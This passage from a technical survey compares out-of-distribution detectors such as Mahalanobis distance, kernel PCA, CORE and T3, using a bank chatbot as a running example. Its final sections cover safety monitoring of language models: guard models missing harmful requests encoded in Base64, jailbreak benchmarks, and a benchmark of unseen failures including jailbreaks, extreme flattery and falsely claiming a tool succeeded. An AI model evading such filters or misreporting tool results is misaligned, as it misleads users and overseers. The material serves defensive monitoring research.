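Several versions of the detector avoid estimating or inverting the full matrix. The table shows how each would score the two messages in the bank example that are 0.1 from their class mean, and how much storage each would need for CLINC150. The low-rank version keeps one direction in the bank example and 100 for CLINC150.

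| Version | Score, along (2, −1) | Score, along (1, 2) | Storage for CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 0.56 | 5.00 | 2.8 MB |
| Shrinkage by 10% | 0.58 | 3.57 | 2.8 MB |
| Diagonal | 0.93 | 1.67 | 0.46 MB |
| Low rank | 0.56 | 0 | 0.37 MB |
| Means only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.46 MB |

**Shrinkage** mixes the estimated matrix with one that has the same variance in every direction:

*S*<sub>α</sub> = (1 − α) *S* + α *v* *I*,

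where *v* is the average variance and *I* the identity matrix. Very small variances become larger, so the inverse always exists. Shrinkage saves no storage. The Ledoit-Wolf method calculates α from the data, so nobody has to choose it.

**A diagonal matrix** keeps only the variance of each of the *d* numbers and leaves out how they vary together. It adds just 3 KB to the storage for the means. In the example, the second message still scores higher, but by much less.

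**A low-rank matrix** keeps only the directions with the largest variances. According to the report on *ReMaD*, a pretrained model may hardly use some directions for a new dataset, and dividing by their tiny variances magnifies noise. The method keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variance, or 95% if many directions have moderately large variances. On embeddings from three pretrained image models, it did better than both the full matrix and plain distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

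As with PCA, discarding directions can remove the evidence that an input is OOD, which is why the second message scores 0 in the table.

Talur and colleagues tested the diagonal and shrinkage versions on text, with five or ten examples per intent and α = 0.1. The table gives AUROC in per cent and includes the energy score, which uses only the classifier's output, for comparison.

| Dataset | Examples | Full matrix | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Energy |
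|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 71.39 | 94.79 | 94.94 | 93.43 |
| Snips, 5 intents | 25 | 76.63 | 90.46 | 90.23 | 88.92 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.13 | 93.87 | 94.39 | 93.92 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.34 | 94.42 | 94.84 | 94.95 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 96.07 | 95.73 | 96.05 | 95.99 |

With up to 60 examples, either correction raises AUROC by about 9 to 24 points. With 1,500 examples, the full matrix is as good as shrinkage and slightly better than the diagonal matrix. Ledoit-Wolf results differ from those of ordinary shrinkage by less than 0.1 points. For a new bank with five questions per intent, a corrected version is therefore the better choice, and the diagonal version is nearly as accurate as shrinkage with a sixth of the storage.

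This ranking may not hold for other encoders. On images, Maciejewski and colleagues found that no version was best in every test. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, plain distance to the class means had an AUROC of 87.4%, compared with 78.2% for the full shared matrix. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and photographs of house numbers as OOD, plain distance was the worst of the four versions at 75.2%, and the diagonal matrix was the best at 85.9%.

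### Are embeddings Gaussian?

The detector can discard the examples only because it assumes that a mean and a covariance matrix describe each class well. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that if every class is Gaussian and all classes share one covariance matrix, the probability of each class given the embedding has exactly the form of a softmax classifier. They conclude that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such a distribution. But other distributions lead to the same form, so the argument makes the assumption plausible without proving it. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning images to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the softmax classifier. This shows that the class means are well separated, but a detector also depends on the shape of the data far from the means.

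With CIFAR-10 as ID data and images of house numbers as OOD, Lee and colleagues' basic Mahalanobis detector caught 54.5% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The softmax probability caught 32.5%, and ODIN, an improved softmax method, caught 86.6%. The Mahalanobis detector reached 96.4% only after they altered the images before scoring and combined several layers, each with its own means and matrix, so their best result came from a larger detector than the basic one.

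Sun and colleagues rejected the Gaussian assumption with the normality test described earlier. On ImageNet, the detector wrongly accepted 87.43% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, compared with 54.68% for kNN. On three of the four OOD sets, it accepted at least 97%, which is worse than accepting 95% of all images at random. Sun and colleagues attribute these poor results to ImageNet's many classes and complex data, which make the Gaussian assumption less realistic.

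The detector's performance also depends heavily on the network. Across Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet models, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector did better than kNN on average. The bank therefore can't tell from a failed normality test whether the detector will work with its encoder.

### Intent detection

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence for using the Gaussian summary on text, in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three intent datasets and compared the Mahalanobis score with the softmax probability. The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent. "ID flagged" is the share of legitimate queries flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD queries. "OOD accepted" is the share of OOD queries accepted when the detector accepts 95% of legitimate ones.

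| Dataset and score | AUROC | ID flagged | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, softmax | 97.1 | 11.6 | 12.5 |
| CLINC150, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| ROSTD, softmax | 99.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| ROSTD, Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Snips, softmax | 95.3 | 25.5 | 18.2 |
| Snips, Mahalanobis | 97.6 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis score reduced both kinds of error by about 40%. Podolskiy and colleagues did not test kNN, but Lin and Gu later found that Mahalanobis and kNN had almost the same AUROC on these datasets. Replacing the examples with a Gaussian summary therefore does not seem to reduce detection accuracy for fine-tuned intent classifiers.

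Podolskiy and colleagues looked for the reason in the embeddings. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, CLINC150 queries had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the mean of their own class, and the means of different classes were roughly at right angles. Such compact, well-separated classes are easy to summarise. In an older convolutional network, the class means were closer together, with an average similarity of 0.35. On Snips, that network's Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 87.1%, compared with 93.7% for its softmax probability.

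Some of the remaining errors on CLINC150 were labelling mistakes, such as a weather forecast request labelled OOD. Others were near-OOD requests. For example, the assistant could send text messages but not read them aloud, and the detector accepted requests to read a friend's message. The bank would probably see the same kind of error with swallowed and lost cards. The results also depend on fine-tuning. In tests by Gulati and colleagues, the detector was much weaker on pretrained embeddings of newsgroup posts.

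### Repairs for classifiers

Mahalanobis++ scales embeddings to length one, which makes them fit the Gaussian assumption better. This scaling improved detection on those ImageNet models and adds no storage.

**Relative Mahalanobis distance** compares an input's distance to the ID data with its distance to a broader reference distribution, much as FLatS does with nearest neighbours. It needs a second mean and a second matrix, which would raise the storage for CLINC150 from 2.8 MB to 5.2 MB.

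Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises news, using 10,000 general web texts for the reference distribution. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID texts, the method accepted 8.7% of OOD texts when applied to embeddings of the generated summaries, compared with 41.5% for ordinary Mahalanobis. They could not use it with fewer than 1,024 reference texts because the second matrix could not be inverted.

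A poorly matched reference can make detection worse. On a translation model's input embeddings, relative Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 30% for legal texts, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. The relative version therefore usually rated legal texts as more familiar than the ID data, presumably because the legal texts were even less like the reference texts.

**Class-wise variance.** *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) also uses the distances to the other classes. An ID image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an OOD image tends to be fairly far from all of them. For example, with five classes, an ID image might have distances of 1, 10, 10, 10 and 10, which have a variance of 13. An OOD image with distances of 6, 8, 8, 9 and 9 has a variance of only 1.2. MahaVar adds this variance to the Mahalanobis++ score as evidence that the input is ID. The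 detector has already computed all the distances, so the variance needs no extra storage and very little time.

Kim and Yoon report better detection than with earlier Mahalanobis methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their explanation assumes that all class means are equally far apart, which for *C* classes requires an embedding with at least *C* − 1 dimensions. A 768-dimensional embedding has enough for CLINC150's 150 intents but not for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their proof also uses ordinary distances, whereas the score uses Mahalanobis distances. They tested only images, and an unsupported banking question close to one known intent could still have a high variance.

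### Keeping information about tokens

None of these repairs recovers what a detector loses by averaging a text's token vectors. AP-OOD, the token-level detector by Hofmann and colleagues, changes the averaging itself. It starts from the fact that a squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over *d* directions *w*<sub>j</sub>:

Σ<sub>j</sub> (*w*<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup> *z̄* − *w*<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup> *μ*)²,

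where *z̄* is the average of the text's token vectors and *μ* is the mean of the ID data. AP-OOD learns the directions from ID texts and replaces *z̄* with a different weighted average for each direction. A token *z*<sub>t</sub> gets a weight proportional to exp(β *w*<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>*z*<sub>t</sub>), so tokens that point in direction *w*<sub>j</sub> count for more. It computes *μ* with the same kind of weighting over all ID tokens. If β is 0, all tokens count equally and the formula gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

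Suppose every ID text has two tokens, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every OOD text has two tokens, at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The tokens average to (0, 0) in both kinds of text, so a detector that uses only this average can't tell them apart. With *w* = (1, 1) and β = 1, the first ID token gets 98% of the weight, and the weighted average has a dot product of 1.93 with *w*. For an OOD text, the dot product is 0.

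After training, AP-OOD no longer needs the ID tokens, because it can store each *w*<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>*μ* as a single number. AP-OOD is as large as the covariance matrix, about 4.2 MB for the summarising model (*d* = 1,024). A version 16 times as large raised the average AUROC on the model's input embeddings from 98.9% to 99.4%.

The next table gives AP-OOD's results beyond those for the input embeddings. Each figure is the percentage of OOD texts the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID texts. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, needs no stored summary.

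| Model and embeddings | Mahalanobis | Perplexity | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, generated text | 41.5 | 63.2 | 16.3 |
| Translation, generated text | 84.3 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Pythia-160M, input text | 76.1 | 59.3 | 55.8 |

Pythia-160M is a small general-purpose language model, and this test treated its whole pretraining corpus as ID. AP-OOD performed best in all three settings, but in two of them it accepted more than half of the OOD texts, and perplexity did nearly as well in those two.

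AP-OOD can learn from ID texts alone, but Hofmann and colleagues chose its settings by testing candidates on general web texts as OOD examples. On the summarising model's input embeddings, the share of OOD texts accepted ranged from 4% to 25% across the positive values of β they tried. The bank could use general web texts in the same way, but this would not test how well the detector handles unsupported banking questions.

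AP-OOD is also slower than the ordinary Mahalanobis detector. On an A100, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds for a batch of 32 texts with 512 tokens each, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for Mahalanobis and 28 for the encoder. Generating the summaries took about 35 seconds per batch, so rejecting a whole batch before generation can save much more time than the detector takes.

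## Kernel feature maps and other fixed-size scores

Gaussian summaries are small, but they fit badly when the data have a curved or irregular shape. Kernel methods can describe such shapes by turning each embedding into a new vector that depends non-linearly on distances, and then summarising the new vectors. Scoring an input takes a fixed amount of arithmetic and no search.

### Reconstruction error

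PCA, which can shorten embeddings for faster search, can also work as a detector by itself:

1. Compute the mean *μ* of the ID embeddings and the *q* directions in which they vary most. These directions form the columns of a matrix *U*.
2. Subtract *μ* from a new embedding *z*.
3. Remove the part of the result that lies along the *q* directions.
4. Use the length of the remainder, the reconstruction error, as the OOD score:

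*s*(*z*) = ‖(*z* − *μ*) − *UU*<sup>T</sup>(*z* − *μ*)‖.

The bank's four scaled questions have 98% of their variance along the direction (2, −1). If the detector keeps only that direction, the card question scores 0.00 and the tomato question scores 1.12.

This score measures distance only along the directions that a low-rank Mahalanobis detector discards. An embedding at *μ* + (2, −1) would score 0, even though it is more than 1.7 away from each of the four questions.

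*Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model* (2024) applies PCA to embeddings of computer commands. A command that scans every network port of a machine had a reconstruction error of about 230, which put it among the ten most unusual of 10 million test commands. This is a single example, so it doesn't establish an error rate. On ImageNet photographs, plain PCA was close to useless, accepting 84% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

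### The Cosine-Gaussian kernel

In 2024, Fang and colleagues looked for a better version of PCA by asking why kNN works. They took two things from it, the scaling to length one and the Euclidean distance, and combined them in a kernel:

*K*(*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>) = exp(−γ ‖*z*<sub>1</sub>/‖*z*<sub>1</sub>‖ − *z*<sub>2</sub>/‖*z*<sub>2</sub>‖‖²).

The constant γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With γ = 1, stored question 2 has a similarity of 0.99 to the card question and 0.24 to the tomato question.

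Each kernel value is the dot product of two longer vectors, Φ(*z*<sub>1</sub>) and Φ(*z*<sub>2</sub>). Kernel PCA is ordinary PCA on these vectors, and a flat subspace in their space can correspond to a curved region in the original embedding space. For a Gaussian kernel, however, Φ(*z*) has infinitely many entries.

The classic way around this is to work with a matrix of the kernel values for all pairs of examples. For ImageNet, the matrix would take 6.6 TB at 4 bytes per number. The detector would also have to compare each new input with every example, as kNN does. Fang and colleagues therefore approximate Φ with a vector of *M* numbers, which they can compute directly.

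### Random Fourier features

The first approximation does not depend on the data:

1. Draw *M* random vectors ω<sub>i</sub> from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2γ in every direction, and *M* random angles *u*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 2π.
2. Scale each embedding to length one and compute *M* features, √(2/*M*) cos(ω<sub>i</sub> · *z* + *u*<sub>i</sub>).
3. Run PCA on the features of the ID examples.
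4. Score a new input by the reconstruction error of its features.

This works because, by a cosine identity, the product of two texts' features averaged over the random angles depends only on cos(ω<sub>i</sub> · (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)). Averaging that cosine over the random vectors gives exactly exp(−γ‖*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>‖²). With 4,096 features, the dot product typically differs from the true kernel value by 0.01 to 0.02.

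The detector stores the random vectors and angles, the mean of the features, and the *M* × *q* matrix of kept directions, but no examples.

### The Nyström method

The second approximation describes each text by its similarity to *M* selected ID examples, the landmarks:

1. Compute the kernel values between all pairs of landmarks, and factor the resulting matrix as *VΛV*<sup>T</sup>, where *Λ* is diagonal.
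2. For each text, compute its similarity to every landmark and multiply the list of similarities by *Λ*<sup>−1/2</sup>*V*<sup>T</sup>. The dot product of two such vectors approximates the kernel.
3. Run PCA and compute reconstruction errors as before.

Suppose the bank uses questions 1 and 4 as landmarks, sets γ = 1, and keeps one direction. The mean of the four stored questions' features is (0.89, 0.13).

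| Message | Similarity to question 1 | Similarity to question 4 | Features | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost card | 0.97 | 0.54 | (0.83, 0.54) | Below 0.01 |
| Tomato plants | 0.14 | 0.04 | (0.10, 0.12) | 0.79 |

The tomato question resembles neither landmark, so its features are close to zero and far from the mean.

This detector stores the landmarks, the *M* × *M* matrix from step 2, the mean and the kept directions. In their 2025 extension, Fang and colleagues choose as landmarks the training images on which the classifier is least confident. They argue that such images lie near the edge of the ID data, where a random sample leaves large gaps. Choosing landmarks this way requires a trained classifier, and therefore labels. It could also favour irrelevant messages that slipped into the bank's data, as greedy coreset selection does.

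### Results on ImageNet

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, averaged over four sets of OOD images. The third column is the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

| Detector | Length-one scaling | OOD accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | No | 84.41% | 57.46% |
| PCA | Yes | 58.40% | 83.86% |
| Gaussian kernel, random features | No | 94.88% | 50.60% |
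| Gaussian kernel, random features | Yes | 48.60% | 87.53% |
| Gaussian kernel, random landmarks | Yes | 49.94% | 87.17% |
| Gaussian kernel, low-confidence landmarks | Yes | 38.15% | 91.02% |
| kNN | Yes | 53.97% | 85.01% |

Scaling accounts for much of the improvement over plain PCA. The Nyström method's lead over random features comes entirely from the choice of landmarks, since it did slightly worse with random ones. (For landmarks without scaling, the paper prints 38.15% accepted and an AUROC of 35.44%. These cannot both be right, because a detector with the first figure must have an AUROC of at least 58.8%.)

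With contrastive training, kNN accepted 38.47% of OOD images, random features accepted 32.11%, and low-confidence landmarks accepted 20.09%. The landmarks did worse than kNN on photographs of textures, accepting 24% compared with kNN's 16%, but did far better on the other three sets.

The advantage was smaller on a vision transformer, an image network with the same basic design as most text encoders. Landmarks accepted 41.92% of OOD images and random features 51.25%, compared with 56.75% for kNN. The energy score, which stores nothing, did better than either at 40.97%, as did *ViM* (2022), which combines a residual similar to the reconstruction error with the classifier's logits, at 38.83%. The two kernel detectors combined had the lowest rate, 32.20%, but their AUROC was 88.6%, below the 90.7% of an ordinary Mahalanobis detector.

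Both kernel detectors also need γ to be tuned, which Fang and colleagues list as a limitation. The version with landmarks was much more sensitive to γ, which the bank would have to choose without OOD examples.

### Storage and time

For ImageNet, Fang and colleagues report these costs per image, excluding the network:

| Detector | Size | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 4,096 features | 0.46 ms | 93 MiB |
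| Nyström | 2,048 landmarks | 0.21 ms | 83 MiB |

Their exact kNN detector took 15.6 ms and 20 GiB. A random 1% of the training images takes up 105 MB, about as much as either kernel detector, so simple subsampling saves a similar amount of storage. The kernel detectors' detection results are more impressive, since Sun and colleagues' 1% sample still accepted 54.32% of OOD images when the model was trained in the ordinary way.

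The 2024 paper gives only 0.086 ms and 29 MiB for the same 4,096 features. Its storage figure includes only the kept directions and the mean. The 64 MiB difference is exactly the size of 4,096 random vectors of 2,048 numbers each, at 8 bytes per number. Using 4 bytes per number would save 32 MiB.

Fang and colleagues describe the cost as proportional to *M*, but the matrix of kept directions has *M* × *q* numbers, and *q* can be nearly as large as *M*. The 29 MiB implies that they kept about 1,850 directions. With the same settings, the detector would therefore save little on a small reference set such as CLINC150. It would take up 43 MB and need 10.7 million multiplications per query, compared with 46 MB and 11.5 million for exact kNN. With 512 landmarks it would take up at most 3.7 MB, but detection on ImageNet got worse as the number of landmarks fell.

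### A different detector from kNN

The kNN detector accepted 53.97% of OOD images, while kernel PCA with low-confidence landmarks accepted 38.15%. The two must therefore have made different decisions on at least 15.8% of the images, so these results do not show that kernel PCA approximates kNN well. Fang and colleagues found only small differences in the errors between their approximations and exact kernel PCA, but that comparison does not test how closely kernel PCA matches kNN.

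The difference could matter for rare topics, which a kNN detector with *k* = 1 protects from false alarms. Kernel PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and the Nyström version worked best when these covered over 99% of the variance. The bank's 15 exchange-rate questions are 0.1% of its data, so the features that distinguish them could easily be in the discarded 1%. The detector would then give high scores to legitimate exchange-rate questions.

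### CORE: what the classifier leaves unused

CORE, the detector by Yang and colleagues, needs neither a kernel nor a large matrix. The last layer of a classifier has a weight vector *w*<sub>c</sub> for each class *c*, and the logit for that class is *w*<sub>c</sub> · *z*. CORE splits an embedding into a part along the predicted class's weight vector *w* and a remainder at right angles to it:

*z*<sub>∥</sub> = (*z* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*, and *z*<sub>⊥</sub> = *z* − *z*<sub>∥</sub>.

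The remainder has no effect on the predicted class's logit, but Yang and colleagues found that it tends to point in a similar direction for ID images of the same class. CORE therefore works as follows:

1. For each class, average the remainders of some ID examples and scale the result to length one.
2. For a new input, compute the cosine similarity between its remainder and the stored direction for the predicted class.
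3. Compute the energy score with its sign reversed, so that a high value means a confident classifier.
4. Standardise both numbers with their means and standard deviations on ID data, and add them. A low sum indicates an OOD input.

Suppose the lost-card intent has the weight vector (1, 0, 0) and the stored direction (0, 1, 0). A lost-card question at (2, 1, 0.1) and a swallowed-card question at (2, 0.1, 1) get the same logit for this intent. CORE can still tell them apart, because the remainder's cosine similarity to the stored direction is 0.995 for the lost-card question and 0.10 for the swallowed-card question.

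The sum can miss an input with an unusual remainder if the classifier is very confident, although Yang and colleagues say that it flags an input if either number is unusually low. The two numbers are also correlated, at 0.30 and 0.40 in the two cases they plotted.

CORE stores one direction per class, which takes about 8 MB for ImageNet and would take 0.46 MB for CLINC150. Once the classifier has computed its logits, scoring takes on the order of *d* operations. For a CLINC150 query, that is roughly 3,000 multiplications, compared with 0.7 million for a Mahalanobis detector.

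Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 other detectors, including the 2024 version of kernel PCA. The table gives AUROC, in per cent, on ImageNet for three networks, averaged over eight OOD sets. Detectors that needed training images were given only 1% of them.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| kNN | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 |
| Kernel PCA, random features | 80.0 | 77.2 | 86.7 |
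| Mahalanobis with scaling | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| CORE | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 |

Kernel PCA beat kNN on all three networks when both used 1% of the training images. With all the images, kNN rose to 79.5%, 77.8% and 85.9%, about the same as kernel PCA's results with 1%. The kNN result of 44.8% with 1% is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding that a 1% sample does almost as well as the full set. An unsuitable *k* might explain part of the discrepancy, but kNN did even worse on that network with 10% of the images.

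CORE changed by at most 0.8 points when using anywhere from 1% to 100% of the images, so about 13 examples per class were enough. It was weaker on OOD images that closely resemble the ID data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, its AUROC was 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for energy alone. The bank's unsupported card questions are probably a similar case.

### Tests on text

Nobody seems to have published a test of the Cosine-Gaussian detector on text embeddings, and Yang and colleagues tested CORE only on images. The nearest evidence is a comparison of ViM with kNN on a fine-tuned RoBERTa, in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023). The table gives AUROC in per cent, and its last two rows are averages over six pairs of datasets each.

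| ID data and OOD data | kNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines; unfamiliar news categories | 80.1 | 79.9 |
| News headlines; tweets | 92.9 | 89.2 |
| News headlines; IMDB film reviews | 99.8 | 90.6 |
| Newsgroup topics; other newsgroup topics | 96.6 | 98.1 |
| Customer or film reviews; reviews from another source | 92.3 | 91.2 |

ViM beat kNN on all six newsgroup pairs and nearly matched it on unfamiliar news categories, the case most like the bank's. For the 66,223 training headlines, kNN stores 203 MB, while ViM's matrix takes up at most 2.4 MB. ViM did worst when the ID texts were short and the OOD texts long. The headlines average 10 words and the IMDB reviews 231, and Baran and colleagues suspect this difference is the cause. A bank whose stored questions are all short should test a detector like ViM on long messages, such as pasted emails.

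Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, used random Fourier features differently, building them into the output layer of BERT so that the classifier becomes less certain as inputs get farther from the training data. They also limited how much each hidden layer can distort distances. They report better OOD detection than other single-model methods achieve. But the developer has to train the classifier this way from the start, whereas kernel PCA and CORE work with an existing classifier.

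## Detectors running beside large language models

If the bank replaces its classifier with a large language model that writes its own answers, it also has to screen for harmful requests, such as a message asking how to launder money. Companies usually do this with a guard model, a classifier trained on safe and unsafe text. Guard models often miss kinds of abuse that were not in their training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe requests, but only 12% when the same requests were encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. An OOD detector treats safe texts as its ID data and flags whatever is unlike them, so it may catch new kinds of abuse.

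### Twelve features from three encoders

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues built a detector of this kind, called T3, in *Trust The Typical*. It works as follows:

1. Embed about 40,000 safe texts with three encoders, and scale the embeddings to length one.
2. For each encoder, draw a ball around every safe text that reaches as far as its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the safe texts.
3. Describe a new text by four features per encoder, all based on which texts lie in which balls.
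4. Score the resulting 12 numbers with a small density model fitted to safe texts only, either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine.

The four features come from *Forte* (2024), a detector for images:

| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the new text lies in the ball of any safe text, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of safe texts whose balls contain the new text, divided by *k* times the number of safe texts |
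| Recall | Share of the safe texts that lie in the new text's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if any safe text lies in the new text's own ball, otherwise 0 |

The new text's own ball reaches as far as its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other new texts, not among the safe ones.

The reference set takes 0.49 GB (40,000 × 3 × 1,024 × 4 bytes) at 1,024 numbers per embedding, and the sizes of the balls add only 0.5 MB. T3 also works with far fewer texts. Its AUROC was already high on most benchmarks with 500 safe texts and levelled off at about 90% with 1,000, whose embeddings take up 12 MB.

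### Detection results

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures appear to give the share of harmful prompts accepted when 95% of safe prompts pass. In one test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, the FPR95 was 4.35%, which corresponds to 2 harmful prompts but not to a whole number of safe ones. In another test with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, it was 22.17%, which corresponds to 133 harmful prompts or 332.6 safe ones. If the figures do measure accepted harmful prompts, the reported 40-fold reduction in "false positive rates" is a reduction in missed harmful prompts rather than false alarms.

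The table uses that reading. It compares the version of T3 that uses a support vector machine, a kNN detector with one encoder, and Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. Each cell gives AUROC and the share of harmful texts accepted, both in per cent.

| Harmful texts | T3 | kNN | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive tweets | 99.4 / 2.0 | 80.3 / 90.0 | 92.1 / 51.7 |
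| Civil Comments, toxic online comments | 96.8 / 17.2 | 80.0 / 87.9 | 97.1 / 14.1 |
| AdvBench, direct harmful requests | 95.8 / 17.3 | 42.5 / 100 | 79.0 / 95.6 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful requests | 86.2 / 45.4 | 67.2 / 95.6 | 72.3 / 98.0 |
| BeaverTails, harmful questions | 60.8 / 87.6 | 22.1 / 99.7 | 79.2 / 84.3 |

T3 beats kNN everywhere, but it does best when the harmful texts are tweets. Its safe texts are mostly instructions and questions to chat assistants, and even harmless tweets differ from these. Part of the 99.4% may therefore come from the texts being tweets rather than from their being harmful. On BeaverTails, where the harmful texts are also questions to an assistant, T3 does much worse than Perspective API.

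### Scoring a single prompt

Two of the four features depend on which other messages are in the batch. In this example, the safe texts are the bank's four stored questions and *k* = 1, so each safe text's ball has a radius of 0.28. The card question and the tomato question are 1.29 apart, so if the batch contains only these two, each has a ball of that radius. The last column shows what happens when another gardening question, very similar to the tomato question, joins the batch.

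| Feature | Card question | Tomato question | Tomato question, with a similar one in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Density | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tomato question has a coverage of 1 when it is the only one of its kind, and looks unusual on all four features only when the new texts include another question like it. The same can happen to a legitimate message. If a second customer sent a card question only 0.05 away from the first, the first one's recall and coverage would also fall to 0. Recall and coverage can't be computed for a prompt that arrives alone, because it has no neighbours among new texts.

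Batch size matters too. Ganguly and colleagues prove that a safe text's expected recall is *k*/*n* in a batch of *n* texts. For the same *k*, expected recall is more than 300 times higher in a batch of 32 than in a test set of 10,000, so a density model fitted at one of these sizes would misjudge ordinary texts at the other.

Most of T3's accuracy comes from two of its four features, recall and coverage. In a comparison on four datasets, T3 accepted 0.1% to 1.6% of harmful texts with all four features, 0.1% to 3.9% with recall and coverage alone, and 21% to 35% with only precision and density, which work for a single prompt. The benchmarks contain up to 10,000 harmful texts from one source, so most harmful texts have similar ones nearby, which favours recall and coverage. These two features may help less in real use, where an attack may be the only one in its batch.

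The bank could not fix this by measuring each prompt's own ball against a constant set of safe prompts instead of the current batch, because the features would then contain almost no information. The constant set and the reference set come from the same distribution, so by symmetry the ball is expected to contain the same share of reference texts wherever the prompt lies. For single prompts, the 21% to 35% range is probably the better guide.

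### The encoders cost more than the search

The three encoders have about 1.5 billion parameters in total, of which roughly a billion are used in the arithmetic for each token. The table compares the encoders with the search for a 20-token text.

| Part of T3 | Multiplications | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Three encoders | 21 billion | 3 GB at 2 bytes per number |
| Search of 40,000 safe texts | 0.12 billion | 0.49 GB at 4 bytes per number |

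The search adds only 0.6% to the arithmetic, and it would need about 7 million safe texts to equal the rest of the arithmetic. Reducing the reference set to 1,000 texts saves nearly half a gigabyte but hardly any time. Dropping one encoder would save about a third of the time, though it might reduce accuracy.

Ganguly and colleagues' formula for scoring time adds the number of safe texts to the embedding length. It should multiply them, because the detector compares every number in the new embedding with every safe text. The error makes little difference at 40,000 texts, but it would matter to someone planning a reference set of millions.

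### Checking answers while the model writes

Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. T3 checked each answer every 20 tokens, in batches of 32, so the system could stop a harmful answer midway. The model and the detector shared one Nvidia H200 graphics card.

| Prompts | Time without T3 | Time with T3 | Overhead | Added time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
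| 500 | 6.34 s | 6.44 s | 1.5% | 0.2 ms |
| 5,000 | 38.01 s | 40.29 s | 6.0% | 0.5 ms |

These times leave out T3's one-time startup, which takes about 10 seconds. The detector used only 1,000 safe texts here, but 40,000 should give similar times because the search is such a small part of the total.

The overhead is low because the checks run while the model is generating, when many of the chip's arithmetic units are idle. Ganguly and colleagues ran this test with OPT-125M, which is far smaller than T3's own encoders. They chose it because it generates quickly, which leaves little time for the checks. The checks would probably fit more easily within a larger model's generation time.

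Long answers take more computation to check, because each check reads the whole answer so far. For an answer of 256 tokens, the 12 checks read 20 + 40 + … + 240 = 1,560 tokens, six times as many as the model wrote. In a separate test on finished answers of up to 256 tokens, T3 took about 150 milliseconds for a batch of 64, or 2.3 milliseconds per answer. At that speed, only about 17,000 checks fit into 40 seconds, or three to four per prompt, so the answers in the vLLM test were probably short, or the program postponed many checks. The overhead may therefore be higher than 6% for a bank whose assistant writes long answers.

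T3 is comparable in speed to small guard models on finished answers. For the same batch of 64, DuoGuard (0.5 billion parameters) took 108 milliseconds and MD-Judge (7 billion parameters) took 1,524 milliseconds.

### Reusing a guard model's activations

If the bank already runs a guard model, a detector can use the vectors the guard computes, called activations, and needs no encoder of its own. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested this on their MOOD benchmark (*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, 2026). They trained guard models on about 85,000 conversations but left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), extreme flattery, insecure code, and answers that claim a tool worked when it did not.

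Their detector fits one Gaussian to the guard's last-token activations on safe conversations, then adds a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the guard's score. They chose the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no examples of the new failures. They also tested perplexity under a second language model, fine-tuned on safe conversations.

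The table gives the average share of the seven new failures caught, in per cent, when the system flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Guard model | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
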